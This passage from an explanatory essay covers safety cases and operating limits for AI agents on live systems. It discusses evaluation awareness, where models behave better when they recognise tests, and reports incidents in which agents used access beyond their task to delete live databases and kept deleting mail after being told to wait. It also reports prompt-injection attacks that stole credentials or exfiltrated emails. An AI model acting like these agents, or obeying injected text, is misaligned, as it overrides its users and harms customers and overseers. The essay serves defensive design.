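Simple counting can look attractive next to an argument that depends on so many judgements. Suppose a company will let an agent work unreviewed if it commits at most one destructive act per 100,000 tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs about 300,000 tasks without a destructive act to show this with 95% confidence. If the agent commits one, the company needs about 474,000 tasks in total, and if it commits two, about 630,000.

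Agents reach such numbers much faster than cars do. An agent that handles 5,000 tasks a day gets to 300,000 in two months, and a company can run many copies at once. At 5,000 tasks a day, the limit still allows a destructive act every 20 days, so the company should first decide whether the limit is strict enough. The same arithmetic applies to agents, but the tasks have to meet three conditions that are harder to satisfy.

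Someone has to know whether the agent did anything destructive during the tasks. This can be harder to notice than a car crash, because an agent can overwrite a file that nobody opens for months. If the company notices 80 percent of destructive acts, it needs 375,000 tasks in which it notices none. If it notices 14 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's hired testers caught, it needs about 2.1 million.

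Like test miles, the tasks have to resemble the agent's future work. Suppose 1 percent of them, or 3,000, involved a live database. The clean record on those tasks supports a bound of only one in 1,000. If database work later grows to half of the same agent's tasks, the overall bound weakens from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,000.

The model an agent runs on usually changes over time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies build on another firm's model, which that firm may update without notice. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers can freeze the design they assessed. If the supplier changes the model every six weeks, an agent that does 5,000 tasks a day completes only 210,000 on each version, so the company never reaches 300,000 tasks on a single version.

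As with Waymo's older miles, a company can carry the old count forward only by arguing that the new version is no worse. A short test can support part of that argument. If an update makes the agent destructive once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks will reveal it about 95 percent of the time. If the new fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, the same test has a 3 percent chance of finding it. The company could learn more by rerunning all 300,000 of its old tasks on copies of the original files. At ten cents a task this would cost $30,000, which is cheap compared with sending a fleet of cars around the same streets after every update. But a rerun is evidence only if the model behaves the same way on the copies as it would on real files.

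### When the model knows it's a test

A language model can recognise that it is being tested, and may behave better as a result, without being programmed to do so. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. An implausible company name or a folder of secrets left open may be enough to reveal the test. Driving software does not normally behave better during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did recognise emissions tests and reduce their emissions, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

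Anthropic treats evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a possible weakness in its safety arguments. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 discussed the issue under the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. In August, the company listed the possibility that evaluation awareness is more prevalent than it believes. That possibility is hard to rule out. Developers can count how often a model remarks that something looks like a test, but the count is a minimum because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

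If a model recognises some of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about how it behaves in real work.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative tests out of 300,000 | Upper bound on destructive acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 percent | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 90 percent | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

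Even the table understates the problem, because it assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless tests equally often. A request to rename some files looks the same in a test as in real work, but a test in which the agent could wipe a bank's records undetected looks staged. The company most needs tests of this second kind to be informative. A model can also mistake real work for a test, and might then be careless with files it believes are fake.

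One response is to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from logs of real work. Another is to check whether the tests catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic has done this, but its experiments show only that the tests catch the kind of misbehaviour its researchers thought of and managed to train.

Monitoring the model during real work avoids the problem, since there is no test to recognise. In the August report Anthropic describes automated monitoring of its own staff's use of the models, most of it after the fact, along with sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that can block an action. Monitoring also provides a check on the tests. If a model commits no destructive acts in 300,000 tests but a dozen in 300,000 monitored tasks, the tests are not representative, whatever the reason. However, monitoring after the fact finds a destructive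 act only once it has harmed somebody. It can support a decision to continue without a human overseer much better than the original decision to remove one.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aerospace, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the last aircraft retires. They list what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce it, and record why. The aircraft's safety comes from those decisions rather than from passing a test. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for language models mostly begin once the model is finished and amount to a claim that the developer looked for problems and found none.

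Feakins and colleagues also object that these arguments pay too little attention to the organisation around the model. Hilton and colleagues, in a paper on open problems with AI safety cases, implied that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for models of low capability. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is closer to the truth, since the safety of a powerful model that nobody can fully inspect depends more on the people who run it.

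Anthropic's own history supports them here. The company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had noticed, and Anthropic had to downgrade a verdict it had given itself in February. No test of the model could have revealed the fault, because it was in how the company had set up its service. A hazard analysis might have revealed it if it had covered what would happen if a filter was off and how the company would find out.

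The criticism fits the 2024 template better than it fits the August report, in which Anthropic discusses how it trained the models and gives a kind of hazard list in the eight routes to catastrophe. But Anthropic's argument that the list is complete is essentially that it thought hard about it. The list also starts from misaligned aims, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misreading "clean up" and deleting a customer's archive. For most companies, whether a person should stay in the loop depends on the risk of such mistakes.

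Lee and colleagues explain why the engineers' methods won't fully transfer to language models. An aircraft designer works from a specification and can say what each part is for, but a language model's developer trains it on a huge amount of text and discovers afterwards what it can do. Some early decisions do affect safety, and Feakins and colleagues suggest changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. But the developer can't trace each of the model's behaviours to a design choice, so the safety argument has to rely more on testing than it would for an aircraft.

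A sharper objection comes from within AI research. Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. The Nimrod safety case is an example of what Greenblatt fears. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that the objection applies to cases written at the end to justify a decision.

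That answer is also a reason to write rough safety cases early, before much depends on them. Goemans and colleagues offered their template as a proof of concept and noted that developers who run capability tests and then release a model already rely on an unstated argument. Writing the argument down shows which steps lack support. Bowman and colleagues described their pilot as practice for obligations that might come later, and METR's review in May gave Anthropic a list of ways to improve its staff survey. The miscounted answer in February did not change the conclusion, because other evidence supported it. By August the indicator stood at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, so close that an error of that size could have changed the result.

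## Operating limits for an agent that acts on live systems

Anthropic's safety argument for its models covers catastrophes, but most companies that use agents worry about more ordinary problems, such as losing customer records. In 2025 and 2026 several agents deleted live data or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in something they read, usually because they had permissions their task didn't require. A company could prevent much of this by giving its agent a fallback for when it can't continue and an operational design domain (ODD), which is a set of conditions the agent must stay within, like those set for a robotaxi.

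### Three agents with too much access

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system customers never see. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a token, a digital key for giving commands to another service, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, so rental companies lost bookings, and some had no record of the people arriving to collect a car.

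The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it on the website, but deleted it at once if a program sent the command. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's settings, but these were only text for the model to follow. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, alerted Railway within ten minutes, according to a copy of his post on Readwise. He believed his newest recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered all the data.

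In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost an inbox to her AI agent, OpenClaw. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that she had tried it for weeks on a test inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to delete from her real inbox, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). It began deleting anyway. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which an agent's software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Her instruction to wait was apparently lost. She used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. The agent had permission to delete her mail the whole time, and her instruction in the conversation was the only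 restriction on using it.

Cline makes a coding tool with about 90,000 downloads a week, and it used a Claude agent to answer problem reports from the public. According to The Hacker News (2026), a configuration mistake in December 2025 allowed the agent to run any command, so anyone with a free account could put instructions in the title of a report and have the agent carry them out, an attack known as *prompt injection*. An attacker reportedly used it to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software, and on 17 February 2026 published a version that secretly installed OpenClaw on users' computers. StepSecurity, an outside company that monitors software releases, detected that version 14 minutes later, judging by the times in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline withdrew the release that day and found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data.

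### A draft ODD

Suppose the company whose agent cleans up its disk wants a second agent to read customers' emails and correct their orders in a cloud database. This agent would also change the database's structure when the company's programmers ask. It would do both jobs without a human approving its actions. The company might start with these limits.

| Subject | Limit that software can enforce | What still takes judgement |
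|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read mail, write replies, change orders, run prepared database changes; no command line or web browser | Whether a tool suits the request |
| Accounts | A separate account for each job, with a token for this database only and no other credentials on the machine | Very little, once the settings are right |
| Data | Only the orders of the customer who wrote, and at most 20 changed records per email | Whether the new details are correct |
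| Spending | No payment details; a cap of $50 a day on cloud services | Whether a cost is worthwhile |
| Reversible actions | Allowed if staff have tested the undo in the past month | Whether anyone will notice a mistake in time |
| Irreversible actions | No permanent deletion; replies go only to the customer's registered address, after a ten-minute hold | Whether a reply is true, or promises too much |
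| Sources of instructions | Programmers give orders through a signed-in channel; an email can lead only to changes in the sender's own orders | What the email is asking for |

The limit on accounts would have saved PocketOS's database even if the agent had made the same bad choice. The limit has to cover the whole machine, because a narrow token offers little protection if a powerful one is stored in another file. It also means that protecting the live database doesn't depend on the model identifying it correctly. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. With separate credentials for each environment, that confusion would have led to an error message.

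Using two accounts also protects the database from hostile emails. The session that reads customers' mail can't change the database's structure, and the mail never reaches the session that can. Cline's agent had no such division, so a stranger's text reached a session that could run commands.

Other limits make irreversible actions reversible. When a program deletes data, Railway now keeps it for 48 hours, as it already did for data deleted through its website. That would have been long enough for Crane, but if an agent deletes a table at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday, before anyone comes back to work. This company should keep deleted data for at least a week and test whether staff notice a missing table within that time.

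The spending limit addresses a known attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay out cryptocurrency. An agent with no payment details can't make such a payment. A refund is a payment too, so this agent can mark an order for a refund, but a colleague has to issue it.

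Limits enforced by software can fail to stop data from leaking. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an email assistant that a user asked to summarise recent mail. One email contained hidden instructions, and the assistant sent the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial or medical, to an attacker. The assistant could load images only from approved sites, but these included docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. It could therefore send data out by requesting an "image" from an address that contained the data. Superhuman, which makes the assistant, fixed the fault. A safety case should claim, and test, that data can't leave, not only that the assistant contacts approved sites.

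### What software can't judge

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule for an agent: block a destructive command unless it targets a temporary file. Software can check both conditions, but not whether somebody has saved the only copy of a contract in the temporary folder. The paper also notes that innocent actions can cause harm in combination. Reading a password and contacting an outside service are each routine, but doing one after the other may be theft. A rule can forbid that sequence only once someone has thought of it.

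Ma and colleagues built a system that revises such rules using people's verdicts on what the agent did. On 291 recorded sessions, it cut false alarms by up to 94 percent while still catching most unsafe behaviour. But the verdicts can come from users' answers to the agent's requests, so careless approvals could loosen a good rule.

A company can sometimes avoid relying on an agent's judgement by restricting what the agent can see. For each email, software can look up the sender and give the agent access only to that customer's orders. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether a plausible story about a lost password entitles somebody to another person's address. Because senders can forge email addresses, replies go to the registered address, and a customer should have to log in to confirm an expensive change.

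The agent still has to make some judgements, such as which order a customer with three orders means by "please cancel the second one". Most people would find this easy, and a good model usually would too. But one correct answer in a test doesn't show that the model will get such requests right every time.

Suppose the agent handles 400 of 500 kinds of email correctly every time, but gets each of the other 100 kinds wrong on 15 percent of tries. If the company tests each kind once, the agent will fail about 15 tests and score about 97 percent. Even if the programmers fix those 15 kinds, about 85 unreliable ones remain. Testing each kind 20 times, in different wordings, would reveal all but about four of the 100.

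Models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, including reading text and counting. This agent mostly reads text, but customers also send photographs of damaged goods and handwritten forms. The simplest response is to exclude these images from the ODD and pass them to a colleague.

### Guarantees in layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing an agent's checks by when the information they need becomes available.

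- The *user layer* checks the agent's plan against the user's intention and the organisation's rules, before the agent looks at the world.
- The *operational layer* checks whether the current situation is inside the ODD. It also sets the agent's "autonomy envelope": how independently it may act, which tools it may use and how long it may go on before the next checkpoint.
- The *functional layer* monitors each action as it happens, and corrects or stops it.

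The PocketOS case supports this division. A plan to repair the staging environment by deleting a staging volume might have passed a check of the user's intentions. Only Railway's records could show that the volume belonged to the live system, so somebody had to consult them before the command ran.

Each layer comes with a contract, which gives the probability that the layer does its job if its assumptions hold. The user layer's guarantee becomes the operational layer's assumption, and so on. If the three probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three layers hold is at least

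*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If each of the three layers holds for 99 percent of emails, at least 97 percent are handled safely, however the failures are related. That could still mean 30 unsafe emails a day at a company that gets 1,000. Guaranteeing at most one unsafe email in 100,000 this way would require each layer to fail no more than once in 300,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 900,000 emails without a failure to show that even one layer is that reliable, which is about two and a half years of mail.

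Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. The same instruction can also produce a different plan each time, and the company has to redo the estimates when it changes the model. They also note that three checks in a row take time, and that a layer blocking every action would meet its guarantee but make the agent useless. Some researchers would rather train the model to be safe. Bensalem and colleagues welcome that as an addition but doubt that it could replace separate checks, because somebody has to certify the result.

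The claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it sounds. A single program could check the plan, consult Railway's records and then monitor the command. Bensalem and colleagues would answer that such a program still contains the three layers, but counting stages of one program as layers makes the claim true almost by definition. Their example is a robot that visits rooms in a care home, where the functional layer limits speed and force. A database has no direct equivalent of those limits, although a cap on the number of records changed serves a similar purpose.

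Separate layers also let the company test the permission settings and the cap on changed records without a model, and those results remain valid when the model changes. The user layer is much harder to test, because turning a person's informal intention into something a program can check is still an open problem. Most of the judgements in the right-hand column of the draft ODD belong to that layer.

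### A minimal risk condition for a database

For this agent, the equivalent of a robotaxi's minimal risk condition might be:

- The agent's credentials no longer work.
- No change to the database is half finished, and the company's website works with the database as it stands.
- Unsent replies stay in the outbox.
- The person on call has a list of what the agent did and what it left undone.

A separate program should bring this about, because Yue's commands to stop were just more text to the model, and it failed to act on them. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and may make things worse while trying to repair it. The program that takes over should therefore follow instructions that programmers wrote and tested in advance.

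Revoking the agent's credentials immediately can do harm if the agent is in the middle of a *migration*, a change to the structure of a database. Suppose the programmers want to store customers' names in two columns, first name and surname, instead of one. The agent adds two empty columns and copies the names into them, which takes an hour. It then switches the company's web servers to the new columns one at a time and deletes the old column.

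| Trouble starts while the agent is | Pausing | Undoing | Handing over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding columns | Safe, as nothing uses them yet | Remove the empty columns | Can wait until morning |
| Copying names | Safe, though the copies go out of date as customers edit their names | Remove the new columns and start again later | Can wait until morning |
| Switching servers | Harmful, as some servers save names in the old column and others in the new ones | Switch every server back, then copy over any names saved in the new columns | Urgent if the undo fails |
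| Deleting the old column | Too late once the command has run | Restore the column from a backup | Urgent if the new columns turn out to be wrong |

If customers edit four names a minute and the person on call needs 25 minutes to log in, pausing during the switch leaves about 100 records inconsistent, while an automatic undo that takes 30 seconds leaves about two. Undoing isn't always best, though. If the agent has corrected an order and emailed the customer to confirm it, reversing the correction makes the email false. The agent should then leave the order alone and tell a colleague.

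The fallback for this migration would be to pause while the agent is adding columns or copying names, and to undo while it is switching servers. If the undo fails, the program calls a person, and it needs a safe default in case nobody answers. The default here could be to block customers from editing their names, which is annoying but stops the damage from growing. The last step, deleting the old column, should be outside the agent's operational design domain (ODD). A programmer can do it a month later, when it's clear that nothing needs the column.

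The agent should also refuse to start a migration that has no safe stopping points, because it might be interrupted partway through. Some databases can group changes into a single *transaction* and undo all of them if anything interrupts it. A long transaction can lock customers out of the table while it runs, so this works best for quick changes.

### Attackers and the missing mile

Some methods developed for driverless cars work less well for this agent, partly because attackers can write its inputs. Hardly anyone arranges traffic to fool a particular car, but anybody can send the company an email. Suppose one hostile email in 1,000 gets past the agent's defences. An attacker who sends 3,000 different versions then has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker with access to the same model can also test versions privately and send only the one that works.

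Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda, a security company, has already found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Steve Wilson, whom ReversingLabs quotes, had not seen attackers use this technique routinely on a large scale. The company running the agent might therefore process a million emails without an attack succeeding, but mostly because few attackers had tried. To learn how the agent handles such attacks, the company has to hire people to attack it.

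The company also has no good equivalent of miles driven, which are used to calculate crash rates for cars. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often agents ran without causing damage. News coverage doesn't fill that gap, because outlets report failures, as Tom's Hardware did in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, and nobody reports the times when an agent with the same access does its job.

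Even a company with complete records has to choose what to count. Suppose two agents each make two destructive mistakes in a month.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Actions per task | 5 | 200 |
| Tasks per mistake | 500 | 50 |
| Actions per mistake | 2,500 | 10,000 |

Agent B is ten times worse per task but four times better per action. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could advertise whichever looked better. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that an agent with 95 percent accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. A good rate per action can therefore hide how often whole tasks fail.

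The best unit depends on the danger. For destructive mistakes, the company could count commands that delete or overwrite live data. For prompt injection, it could count hostile emails in tests. Each danger would then have its own rate and its own 3/*n* calculation, and the company couldn't combine the rates into a single figure as easily as Waymo can report crashes per million miles.

### New tasks and shared mistakes

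A robotaxi does the same job every day, but people keep giving an agent new tasks. Yue's agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox. The rules can change too. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system, and that the agent still had permission to change the database. A freeze should switch off the agent's permission to write to the database, as well as appear in its instructions.

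The company can estimate how often its agent will receive new kinds of request by using the method from the discussion of Waymo's recalls. If 8 of its last 400 requests were of a kind that appeared only once, about 2 percent of the next ones will be of a new kind. At 1,000 emails a day, that is 20 requests, few enough for a person to read properly. The ODD could require the agent to pass to a person any kind of request it has handled fewer than, say, 50 times under supervision. Deciding whether a request is new takes judgement, so the company should also check a random sample of the requests that the agent treated as familiar. If one kind keeps going wrong, the company can remove it from the ODD, as Waymo did with freeways.

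Shared mistakes are a problem for robotaxi fleets too, but copies of one language model work for thousands of unrelated companies. An email that fools one company's agent may fool the others, and no single company sees enough of the attacks to recognise the pattern. The supplier may also change the model for every company on the same day.

Within one company, the same model may both do the work and check it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that shared failures make their bound too pessimistic, because layers that fail together fail on fewer separate occasions. This holds when each layer guards against a different danger and all of them have to work. When one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes, shared failures make the bound too optimistic. Suppose the agent obeys one hostile email in 100, and an automatic reviewer misses one bad action in ten. If their mistakes are independent,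 one hostile email in 1,000 succeeds. If the wording that misleads the agent always misleads the reviewer too, the reviewer catches none of these attacks and one in 100 succeeds.

Using another supplier's model as the reviewer should help, although Bensalem and colleagues warn that leading models are trained on much of the same text. The company could measure how often the models fail together by giving both the same 1,000 hostile emails and counting how many fool both. Permission settings can also be wrong, but persuasive wording in an email doesn't affect them.
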